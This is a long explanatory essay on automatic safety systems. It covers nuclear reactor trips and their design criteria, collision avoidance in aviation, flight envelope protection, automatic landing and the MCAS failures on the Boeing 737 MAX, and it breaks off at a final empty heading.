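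For some dangers no single reading will do. If the fuel gets too hot for the water around it, a film of steam forms on the cladding and insulates it, and the cladding's temperature jumps. Engineers track the ratio between the heat flow that would cause this and the actual heat flow, and they want it to stay at or above 1.30. No instrument measures that ratio. The overtemperature trip instead watches ΔT, the rise in the water's temperature as it passes through the core, and continuously recalculates its own setpoint. Leaving out a term that corrects for the speed of temperature changes, the formula in the NRC manual is:

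ΔT setpoint = ΔT₀ × [K₁ − K₂(T − T′) + K₃(P − P′) − f(ΔI)]

ΔT₀ is the temperature rise at full power, T is the average water temperature, P is the pressure, and T′ and P′ are their normal values. ΔI measures how unevenly power is split between the top and bottom of the core. The engineers fix the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ in advance. Hotter water, lower pressure and uneven power each bring the core closer to forming the film of steam, so each lowers the setpoint. Although the trigger is now a formula, the action is still bounded, because anyone can work out from the same readings what the system will do. However, the formula requires more instruments and can be wrong in more ways.

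### The criteria behind the design

The General Design Criteria, in Appendix A to Part 50 of the US nuclear regulations, set out what a protection system must achieve. Seven of them shape the reactor trip. Several refer to anticipated operational occurrences, which are disturbances that engineers expect at least once in a plant's life, such as the loss of outside electricity.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the Westinghouse design responds |
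|---|---|---|
| 20 | Automatic action to keep the fuel within its limits during anticipated occurrences, and to detect accidents and start safety equipment | 16 trip signals and separate signals for emergency cooling |
| 21 | No loss of protection from a single failure; enough redundancy left when a channel is out of service; testing while the reactor runs | Two to four channels and two trains |
| 22 | Natural events, accidents and maintenance must not defeat redundant channels; diversity as far as practical | Separate cable routes and several measured quantities |
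| 23 | Failure into a safe state, or into another state shown to be acceptable | Loss of power drops the rods |
| 24 | Enough separation from the control system that the failure of a shared part leaves adequate protection | Isolation amplifiers and a spare channel |
| 25 | Fuel stays within its limits after any single malfunction of the rod controls, such as accidental withdrawal | Trips on power, temperature and pressure |
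| 29 | An extremely high probability of working in anticipated occurrences | No set number |

The second option in Criterion 23 is essential, although the criterion is often shortened to "nuclear protection must be fail-safe". Besides dropping the rods, the protection system starts the engineered safety features, such as the pumps that inject water after a pipe breaks. The rods drop when power is cut, but according to the NRC manual, the logic must energize a relay to start a pump or open a valve. A pump cannot run without power, and a design that injected cold water into a healthy reactor whenever a wire broke would create its own hazard. When part of this system loses power, it therefore does nothing. Under the second option, the designers must show that this is acceptable, usually because a second train with its own power supply can do the same job.

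### Salem, February 1983

On 25 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey was starting up, at about 12% power, when the water in a steam generator fell to its trip setpoint. The sensors and both logic trains worked, but neither breaker opened. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later, and the rods fell. Investigators then found that both breakers had also failed three days earlier, which nobody had noticed because an operator had happened to trip the reactor manually at almost the same moment.

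The fault at Salem was in the undervoltage attachment, the device that releases the breaker's latch when its coil loses current. Wear and poor lubrication had made it stick on both breakers, which were the same model and had been neglected in the same way. The automatic signal went only to this attachment, but the manual switch also sent current to a second device, the shunt coil, which forced the latch open. A de-energize-to-trip design can still fail if a part that has to move gets stuck.

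If each breaker had failed independently once in 1,000 demands, both would have failed together once in a million demands. They failed together twice in four days, which is an example of common-cause failure.

The NRC responded by telling owners to connect the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well. *Westinghouse RPS System Description* describes the resulting design. The same trip signal cuts the current to the undervoltage coil and energizes the shunt coil, and either coil can open the breaker. Because the coils work in opposite ways, a fault in one is less likely to affect the other.

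In 1984 the NRC also issued a rule, 10 CFR 50.62, for disturbances that require a trip when the rods fail to drop. Engineers had argued over such a rule for more than a decade, and Salem helped settle the matter. The rule requires diverse equipment, different enough from the trip system that one cause is unlikely to disable both. The requirements depend on the reactor's maker. Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox reactors need a second automatic way to drop the rods. Westinghouse reactors need only a separate system that stops the turbine and starts the backup water supply to the steam generators. This limits the rise in pressure and carries heat away while operators shut the reactor down by other means.

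### How often the rods would fail to drop

Criterion 29 requires an "extremely high probability" without giving a figure. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* gives the main estimate, based on plant records from 1984 to 1995. The automatic trip fails on demand with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 50,000. Counting an operator's manual trip as a backup lowers the estimate to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. If nuclear plants used safety integrity levels, the automatic figure would be in the SIL 4 band.

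Operating experience alone could not have established this figure. By the rule of three from the previous section, supporting 2 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence takes 150,000 trips without a failure, which would take fifty reactors 600 years at five trips each per year. The researchers instead combined the failure records of transmitters, relays, breakers and rods in a model, so the answer depends on how well the model accounts for failures that share a cause. The period they studied also begins the year after Salem, so it excludes that event.

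Two figures in the NRC manual allow a rough check of Idaho's estimate. For the Surry plant in Virginia, failures of the protection system account for 6.3% of the estimated frequency of core damage, and that frequency would be 1,300 times higher if the system never worked. If F is the first figure and p is the system's failure probability, raising p to 1 would multiply the system's contribution by 1/p and leave the rest unchanged, so the total would be multiplied by 1 − F + F/p. Setting this equal to 1,300 gives a p of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The manual's figures for Sequoyah in Tennessee, 1.3% and 450, give about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The figures come from older risk models with their own assumptions, but both results are within a factor of three of Idaho's estimate.

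The same figures show that the system contributes little to the estimated risk only because it almost always works, which is why it gets so much attention.

### The same program in every channel

In about 15% of the Westinghouse protection systems in the Idaho study, the analog signal processing had been replaced with Eagle-21, a digital system that tests itself continuously. Self-testing finds broken parts quickly, but it doesn't protect against a design error in the program that all four channels run.

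The NRC has had a policy since 1993 on software faults that could disable several channels of a digital protection system at once, and revised it in 2023. Applicants who want such a system must look for these faults and analyse what each would do during an accident. If a fault could remove a safety function, the applicant must provide a diverse means of performing that function or an equivalent one. The diverse means can be a simpler system of good quality or, where there is enough time, an operator's action, and need not be another safety-grade computer. Under the policy, the control room should also have displays and manual controls that the same fault would not disable. The 2023 revision mainly changed how applicants can argue how much diversity a particular function needs, by letting them use risk estimates. Before that, they had to show by conventional accident analysis that the plant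 could cope.

A different method of tripping the reactor probably adds more protection than a second program, because separate teams make some of the same mistakes, as the experiment with 27 versions of one program showed. A hand switch wired straight to the breakers has no program in it, and the Westinghouse design keeps the manual trip independent of the automatic circuits for this reason.

The wider rules may soon loosen. In July the NRC (2026) proposed what it called its most comprehensive update of reactor licensing in decades, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the text of the proposal, would let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria without first getting an exemption and offer risk-informed alternatives to other fixed requirements.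 The Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists the final rule for 26 February 2027, and the current criteria apply until then. If the rule is adopted, more will depend on the quality of each applicant's risk estimates.

### Heat after the trip

A perfect trip stops the chain reaction, but the core goes on producing heat. Splitting uranium leaves behind unstable atoms, which keep decaying and releasing energy whatever the rods do. A common approximation for this decay heat, as a fraction of the power before shutdown, is:

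P/P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a large reactor producing 3,400 megawatts of heat that has run for a year, the formula gives:

| Time since the trip | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 220 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 36 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 16 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 9 MW |

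More careful calculations give a somewhat higher figure for the heat left after an hour. The heat falls steeply at first and then very slowly, and after a day it can still boil away about 25 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the core becomes uncovered, overheats and melts.

Inserting the control rods is therefore not enough to make a reactor safe. NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, which contains the General Design Criteria, defines safety-related parts to include anything needed to "shut down the reactor and maintain it in a safe shutdown condition". Shutting the reactor down takes seconds and needs no power, but it must then be kept in a safe condition for weeks or longer, which in most existing plants requires pumps, valves, electricity and people.

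When an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, the three running reactors tripped automatically and their control rods went in, as designed. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started, again as designed. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled the generators and much of the switchgear. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries. Over the next few days, cooling failed in all three reactors and their cores melted.

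Unit 1, where the core melted first, had a cooling system called an isolation condenser, which needed open valves but no pumps. Steam from the reactor rises into pipes that run through a tank of water, where it condenses, and the water flows back by gravity. To guard against a broken pipe, the designers added a fail-safe circuit that would close the valves if it detected a leak. Japan's government-appointed investigation committee concluded that when the batteries failed, the circuit responded to the loss of power as it would to a leak and sent the signal to close. For hours afterwards, managers believed that the condenser was still cooling the core. Closing the valves would have been the right response to a broken pipe, but it was the wrong one in a reactor with no other cooling.

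## How does automation step in on an aircraft that cannot simply stop?

Automation on an aircraft steps in by changing how the aircraft flies, because it cannot stop the aircraft in the air. Tripping a reactor stops the chain reaction, although the reactor still needs cooling. If both engines of an airliner stop at cruising height, the aircraft can glide for roughly 20 minutes before it reaches the ground. The safe state in flight requires enough speed, height and distance from other aircraft, and a pilot or a machine has to maintain it until the aircraft is on a runway.

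Needless action is also more dangerous in flight. A spurious trip at a refinery loses some production, but an unwanted pull-up can injure passengers or put the aircraft in another aircraft's path. Designers therefore pay close attention to the authority limit, which is the most an automatic function can do, however wrong its inputs. An airliner's collision avoidance system normally only gives the pilots instructions, while envelope protection blocks part of what they command. Ground collision avoidance on a fighter takes the controls for a few seconds, and automatic landing can keep them until the aircraft has stopped.

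### Measuring danger in seconds

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, is the last protection against a midair collision, after air traffic control and the pilots' lookout. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered it for large airliners in 1989, three years after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. It works without help from the ground. Its computer sends radio interrogations to the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay in the reply, and reads its altitude from the reply.

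TCAS II gives two kinds of alert. In a traffic advisory, a voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and a display marks the other aircraft. In a resolution advisory, the voice gives an instruction such as "Climb, climb", and the display shows how fast to climb. According to slides from the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), pilots must not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone but train to obey a resolution advisory immediately.

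A setpoint in miles would work badly, because five miles is a long way between two slow aircraft and very little between two fast ones flying head-on. TCAS uses the time left until the closest approach, called tau:

τ = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles / closing speed in knots

Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have a tau of 3,600 × 5 / 600, or 30 seconds. If they were closing at 150 knots, tau would be two minutes.

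Whether 30 seconds sets off an alert depends on altitude:

| Altitude of own aircraft | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above the ground | 20 seconds | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above the ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350 to 5,000 ft | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000 to 10,000 ft | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000 to 20,000 ft | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
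| Above 20,000 ft | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

In the example, pilots at 15,000 feet would just be reaching the threshold for an instruction. Pilots at 30,000 feet would have received one five seconds earlier, and pilots at 8,000 feet would receive one five seconds later. Longer warning times give more protection, but aircraft routinely fly close together near airports, where the thresholds used at cruising height would keep setting off alerts.

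TCAS tests vertical separation as well as distance. It calculates when the two aircraft will reach the same altitude, and it issues a resolution advisory only if both tests are met. Two airliners that pass 1,000 feet apart in level flight normally trigger no alert.

The formula can understate the danger when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. If they are half a mile apart and closing at 20 knots, tau is 90 seconds, but a slight turn by either could bring them together in far less time. TCAS therefore adds a minimum distance, which is 0.55 nautical miles for a resolution advisory between 5,000 and 10,000 feet.

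### Choosing up or down

Once TCAS has identified a threat, it projects the other aircraft's path and compares climbing with descending. It assumes that the pilot will react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. With 30 seconds to go, the pilot has about 25 seconds to manoeuvre. Allowing for a gentle start, the aircraft moves nearly 600 feet in that time, more than the 400 feet of separation that TCAS aims for at 15,000 feet. If both directions would give enough room, TCAS chooses the one that doesn't cross the other aircraft's altitude. It also picks the mildest instruction that provides enough separation.

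If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two systems coordinate so that the aircraft don't both climb. The first system to select a direction sends the other a message every second restricting it to the opposite direction. Occasionally both select the same direction at the same moment. The system on the aircraft with the higher transponder address then reverses its choice, an arbitrary rule that both computers can apply without negotiating.

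The coordination fails if a pilot does the opposite of what TCAS instructs, as happened over Überlingen in 2002 when one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of its own TCAS. TCAS can strengthen or reverse an instruction when the other aircraft manoeuvres unexpectedly, but on most airliners it has no connection to the flight controls. On some newer Airbus models, the autopilot can fly the instruction itself. Every instruction concerns vertical speed because TCAS measures bearing too crudely to direct turns. When the aircraft begin to move apart, the voice calls "Clear of conflict" and the instruction ends.

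### From written rules to a computed table

The TCAS II logic is a large set of rules and special cases that engineers wrote and repaired over decades. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson's *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* credits it with substantially reducing collision risk but calls it hard to modify or adapt to new sources of position data. Its intended successor, ACAS X, uses a table that a computer optimized in advance.

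The designers first describe an encounter as a set of states. Each state includes the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and any instruction already in force. They then specify how likely each state is to lead to each other state a second later, given a particular instruction. They have to use probabilities because the sensors are noisy and pilots vary in how they behave (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). Finally, they assign a very large penalty to a near collision and smaller penalties to interrupting the pilots or reversing an instruction.

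Engineers call this a Markov decision process, and they solve it by working backwards from the closest approach. If J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, then

J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

Here a is an instruction (or silence), c is its immediate cost, and P is the probability that state s′ comes next. Julian, Lopez and colleagues explain in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the resulting strategy can be stored as a table of numbers. In flight, the computer estimates which states the aircraft may be in, weights the table's entries by how likely each state is, and issues the instruction with the lowest expected cost.

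Suppose, for illustration, that designers assign a penalty of 10,000 to a near collision and 10 to an alert. An alert is then worth issuing if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one in a thousand. The designers must write down, as a ratio, the same trade-off between missed and spurious action that plant engineers make when they choose 1oo2 or 2oo3 voting. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) quotes FAA simulations in which ACAS Xa, the airliner version, improved safety by 20% over TCAS II and produced 65% fewer alerts.

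The action is still bounded, because the table does not change in flight and the same estimate of the situation gives the same instruction. But the table is harder to check by reading. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou) identifies verification challenges in replacing a deterministic model with a probabilistic one. An engineer who finds an odd rule in TCAS can ask why somebody wrote it, whereas an odd entry in the table follows from the costs and probabilities. If the designers have misjudged how pilots respond, the mistake can affect entries throughout the table.

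Adoption of ACAS Xa has been slow. The standard was ready in 2018, but the NTSB found no system in operation by its January 2026 report. European regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment they could not certify in Europe.

### The advisory that never came

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet on approach to Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet's collision avoidance system, TCAS II, was working. Nineteen seconds before the collision, it gave the spoken alert "Traffic, traffic". The alert stayed on until the impact, but the system never issued an instruction to climb.

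The reason was an inhibit, a condition under which a protective function is designed not to act. The reactor permissives that switch off low-flow trips below 10% power work similarly. TCAS stops giving "descend" instructions at about 1,100 feet above the ground. On the way down, it stops giving any resolution advisory below 900 feet, and below 400 feet it also silences the voice for traffic advisories. The jet was already low enough that its TCAS could give only a traffic advisory.

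According to the NTSB, the designers chose these heights to prevent nuisance alerts. In early versions, aircraft waiting to take off set off resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. An instruction to climb away from a harmless aircraft on a taxiway would be disruptive, and crews who often received such instructions would learn to distrust them. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground or in the air, which removes much of this problem, but nobody lowered the inhibit heights. TCAS also gives unwanted instructions when pilots deliberately pass close to traffic they can see, which better transponders do not prevent.

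The remaining alert didn't give the helicopter's position, so during a demanding night approach a pilot would have had to look down at a display, find the symbol and then search outside. The crew also weren't supposed to manoeuvre in response to it. The NTSB thinks they would probably have obeyed a resolution advisory, which may have prevented the collision. When investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what height TCAS stops giving resolution advisories, only one knew. The display shows "TA ONLY" when resolution advisories are inhibited, but a crew that doesn't know the limits can't plan for losing them.

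Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment, running at least 100 variations of each case. They measured the risk of a near midair collision, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Equipment | Effect in the simulated encounter |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, present inhibit heights | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory |
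| TCAS II on the jet, resolution advisories down to 300 ft | Risk more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, resolution advisories down to 300 ft | Risk more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr, a draft helicopter version, on the helicopter | Risk more than 50% lower |

New software alone would not have produced a resolution advisory, because ACAS Xa has the same inhibit heights as TCAS II. The simulations also assumed that pilots obey every resolution advisory within five seconds. Because the simulations covered only one encounter, they don't estimate how many extra advisories a 300-foot limit would trigger on ordinary approaches. That number could be large around Washington, where airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month from October 2021 to December 2024.

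The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA evaluate whether ACAS Xa can safely use lower inhibit heights and, if so, require the change on all aircraft that must carry TCAS. It also wants ACAS X installed on new aircraft and retrofitted to existing ones, a finished standard for the helicopter version, and traffic advisories that state where the other aircraft is. In another simulation, a system that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions would have announced "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision.

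The inhibit was only one factor in the accident. The probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and its failure to act on warnings about the risk. It also includes heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. The limits of the alerting systems appear only as a contributing factor. TCAS was the last layer of protection after the others had failed, and the inhibit removed its strongest alert in the part of the flight where those aircraft were most likely to meet.

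### Limits on what pilots can command

Flight envelope protection acts directly on the controls. An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces, so the computers can block part of a command.

The Airbus A320, in service since 1988, made automatic flight limits standard on an airliner. In normal operation, its computers will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or raise the nose more than 30 degrees. They also limit the load on the airframe to 2.5 times the force of gravity, the load that certification rules require a large airliner's structure to withstand in service. The most valuable limit is on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.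 A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will hold the wing just short of a stall. Without this protection, the pilot would have to find that limit by feel within a few seconds.

On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near the limits, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can go past them. Airbus's hard limits protect better against a panicked pilot, while Boeing's soft limits let the pilot exceed a limit that is wrong for the situation or based on bad data.

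Protection of this kind depends on knowing the aircraft's speed and angles. If the data disappear, the computers can't simply fail safe by letting go, because the pilot's stick works only through them. Airbus therefore defined a series of fallback modes, called control laws, in which the protections drop away but the aircraft remains controllable. In simplified form:

| Control law | Typical condition | What remains |
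|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sensors and computers working | All the limits |
| Alternate | Several sensors or computers lost | The load limit, with weaker or no protection against stalling |
| Direct | Further failures | The control surfaces follow the stick, with warnings but no limits |

The fallback is orderly, but it gives pilots a less protected aircraft when something has already gone wrong. On Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. This was a common-cause failure, so comparing the three channels no longer gave a reliable reading. The autopilot disconnected, and the Airbus A330 switched to alternate law, a control mode without its usual stall protection. The airspeed readings were unreliable for only about a minute, but the pilot flying pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The crew never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people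 on board died.

Keeping full protection on bad data would not obviously have been safer. A computer that can overrule a pilot's nose-up command can also force the nose down needlessly, as happened on Qantas Flight 72 in 2008. A different function, MCAS, did the same in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A protective function with more authority needs better evidence that its inputs are right, and it should probably have less authority when that evidence is lacking.

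### Taking the controls for a few seconds

Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and they can lose consciousness in hard turns. The US Air Force attributed about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. Warnings don't help a pilot who has passed out, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control and pulls the aircraft away from the ground. It entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and later on the F-35.

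The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre, then signals the pilot to take over again.

For example, a jet diving at 30 degrees and 500 knots loses about 420 feet of height every second. Ignoring the time the aircraft takes to build up to 5 g, the pull-up needs about 740 feet, so over flat ground the automatic recovery has to begin above that height to avoid a crash. Flight tests suggested that alert pilots begin their own recovery roughly a second and a half before the last possible moment, which here means at about 1,370 feet. The system therefore has to wait until the jet is below 1,370 feet, or it will interfere with pilots who would have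 recovered without help.

The developers ranked their goals accordingly: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid ground collisions. Avoiding collisions was the system's purpose, but it came last because a sudden 5 g pull-up could cause a crash in close formation, and pilots who found the system a nuisance during low-level flying would switch it off. With this ranking, the developers accepted some missed recoveries to avoid unwanted ones. Reactor designers can instead accept some unneeded shutdowns to avoid missing necessary ones, because dropping the rods unnecessarily is fairly safe.

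In a 2016 training flight over Arizona, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive with its afterburner on. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for him to recover. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive while he was regaining consciousness. By a widely published count from the early 2020s, Auto GCAS has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. These are strong cases because the pilot plainly could not act in several of them, but the count doesn't show how often the system failed to intervene when it should have.

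### Landing without a pilot's hands

Automatic landing keeps control for longer, and in thick fog the pilots may not see enough to take over. Aviation rules distinguish two designs by what happens after a fault. A fail-passive system disconnects without disturbing the aircraft's path, and the pilot must then land by hand or climb away. A fail-operational system can complete the landing after a single fault.

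Fail-passive and fail-operational systems often differ in their number of autopilot channels. With two channels, the system can detect a disagreement but cannot identify the faulty channel, so the only sensible response is to disconnect both. With three, it can outvote the faulty channel and continue on the other two. In fog, airlines can use a fail-passive system only if the pilot can see enough of the runway to land by the time the aircraft descends to about 50 feet. With a fail-operational system, the rules may allow a landing without this check.

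A second fault is dangerous to a fail-operational system only for a very short time. A crew that loses a channel above a set alert height, often 100 or 200 feet, normally abandons the approach, but below that height the crew continues. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the aircraft takes 30 seconds to get from the alert height to a safe speed on the runway. The chance that a given channel fails in that time is about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The chance that at least two of three fail independently is about 2 × 10⁻¹², or two in a trillion landings. Common-cause failures will be far more likely than independent ones, as they were for the pressure transmitters.

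Emergency autoland lands an aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, won the first FAA approval for one in 2020, on a small single-engine aircraft. A passenger can start the system with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It picks an airport based on runway length, weather, terrain and fuel, announces the emergency over the radio, flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. It can be worthwhile on aircraft without three autopilot channels because it only has to be better than having no pilot, while airliner autoland has to be at least as safe as a capable crew. A pilot who recovers can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot.

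The first reported use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. According to the operator, the cabin lost pressure after the aircraft left Aspen, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. The system then engaged automatically because the cabin air had become too thin. Both pilots were conscious and could have disconnected it, but they chose to leave it in control through the landing. Meanwhile, the system had sent controllers an automated radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, and early news reports repeated this.

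## What happens when the protective action is wrong?

The limits on a protective action determine how much harm it does when it is wrong. If the pressure vessel's trip acts on a false reading, one valve closes and the plant loses some production. When a function called MCAS acted on false readings in two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, it repeatedly pushed their noses down until they crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases the logic works as written but the data are bad. The vessel's designers fixed how far the trip can go and what has to happen before it acts again, but Boeing set no effective limit on either for MCAS.

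### How MCAS outgrew its limits

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, mounted higher and farther forward. In a few conditions, such as close to a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than certification rules allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to restore the missing resistance. The software tilted the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the pilots were flying by hand. Airliners don't normally fly in these conditions (FAA, 2020), so most crews should never have encountered MCAS.

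In its early form, MCAS could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, and it acted only if the aircraft was also pulling a high g-force. Boeing then extended it to slow flight, where control surfaces have less effect and the stabilizer has to move farther for the same result. Boeing raised the limit about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees, an increase that Indonesian investigators criticised, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). It also removed the g-force condition, because a slow approach to a stall produces no high g-force, so MCAS could now act on less evidence.

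The remaining evidence came from one angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane on the side of the nose that turns with the airflow. The aircraft had two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total. Pilots can move the stabilizer with a trim switch on the control column. When a pilot trimmed the nose back up and released the switch, MCAS reset, and if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each activation added the same increment regardless of the stabilizer's position. If a pilot reversed 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, then after four rounds the stabilizer would be 4 degrees from where it started. The FAA found that after several activations the crews could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone. A person resets the pressure vessel's trip after finding the blocked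 outlet, whereas on the 737 MAX the pilot's attempt to correct the fault rearmed MCAS.

### Why the safety analysis let it through

Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies only to catastrophic failures. A "major" failure, which makes the crew's job harder but leaves them able to cope, can be 10,000 times as likely. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as major because it assumed pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators as finding that this assumption was incorrect when combined with repeated activations. Boeing had not examined the effects of repeated false activations.

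The three-second figure followed FAA guidance. On earlier Boeing airliners, a pilot could stop a runaway stabilizer by pulling the column back, because a switch under the column cut off the nose-down trim. MCAS had to bypass that switch because it was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an engineer's analysis, quotes an international panel of aviation authorities as saying that, as a result, the pilot also had to use the trim switch within the same three seconds. The analysis argues that Boeing should have rated the failure "hazardous", one step below catastrophic. That rating would have made relying on a single sensor much harder to justify.

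### Two flights

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated sensor that mechanics had installed the day before. A Florida repair company had worked on the sensor in 2017, and nobody caught the error. Shortly after takeoff, its reading differed by 21 degrees from that of the sensor on the other side, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *737 Max crash report finds blame* (2019). MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

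The crew didn't know that MCAS existed. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) accuses Boeing of hiding it from pilots, and of not disclosing that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the fleet. Indonesian investigators spread the blame more widely. Bellamy's (2019) summary of their 89 findings lists the misaligned sensor, poor reporting and pilot training, flaws in MCAS and weak oversight of its certification among the causes. The investigators also thought the airline should have grounded the aircraft after an earlier fault.

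Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, and the aircraft kept flying. The procedure was meant to limit the risk until Boeing rewrote the software. The agency's analysis projected that MCAS could cause 15 more crashes, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The FAA was relying on what the process industries would call an alarm and an operator. British regulators expect that layer to fail about once in every ten times it is needed, and here the alarm was unclear.

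Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off one sensor. The crew knew about MCAS by then, and *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) explains why that did not save them. The procedure called for the pilots to trim by hand with a wheel in the cockpit, but the aircraft was moving so fast that air loads on the tail prevented them from turning it. Their only other option was to switch the electric trim back on, which reactivated MCAS.

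Investigators still disagree about whether the crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's final report gives MCAS and its false input as the single probable cause. The NTSB wanted the crew's handling of the emergency counted as a cause too, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The crew may well have had ways to recover, but a function whose only purpose was to adjust the feel of the controls should not have required a quick, unfamiliar response from them near the ground. The FAA adopted much the same principle for the redesign, requiring that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

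### The bounds that Boeing added

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash and cleared it to fly again 20 months later. The new software changes all the bounds.

| Bound | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A high reading from one sensor | A high reading, with the two sensors within 5.5 degrees of each other |
| Extent | 2.5 degrees each time, with no effective limit on the total | Stops at a point where the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone |
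| Duration | Up to about 10 seconds, then again after a pause | One activation for each high-angle event |
| Reset | Five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switch | Only after the aircraft has returned to a low angle of attack |

The 21-degree difference on the Lion Air flight was nearly four times the new limit, so the redesigned software would have ignored the bad sensor. Requiring two sensors to agree is 2oo2 voting, which is usually a poor choice for a protective function. It suits MCAS because little depends on MCAS working. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* notes that pilots can fly the aircraft without it, and that making it harmless took only small changes. The original design wrongly put avoiding missed activations, which leave the control column somewhat light in a rare manoeuvre, ahead of avoiding false ones, which destroyed two aircraft.

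The limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer matters more than the sensor comparison. Comparing sensors protects against one faulty vane, but not against ice or a software error that affects both vanes. If MCAS still acts wrongly for a reason nobody foresaw, the limit means the pilot can still fly the aircraft. The FAA also had Boeing add a check between the two flight control computers that stops erroneous stabilizer commands from either computer, whatever function issued them.

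### When three sensors were not enough

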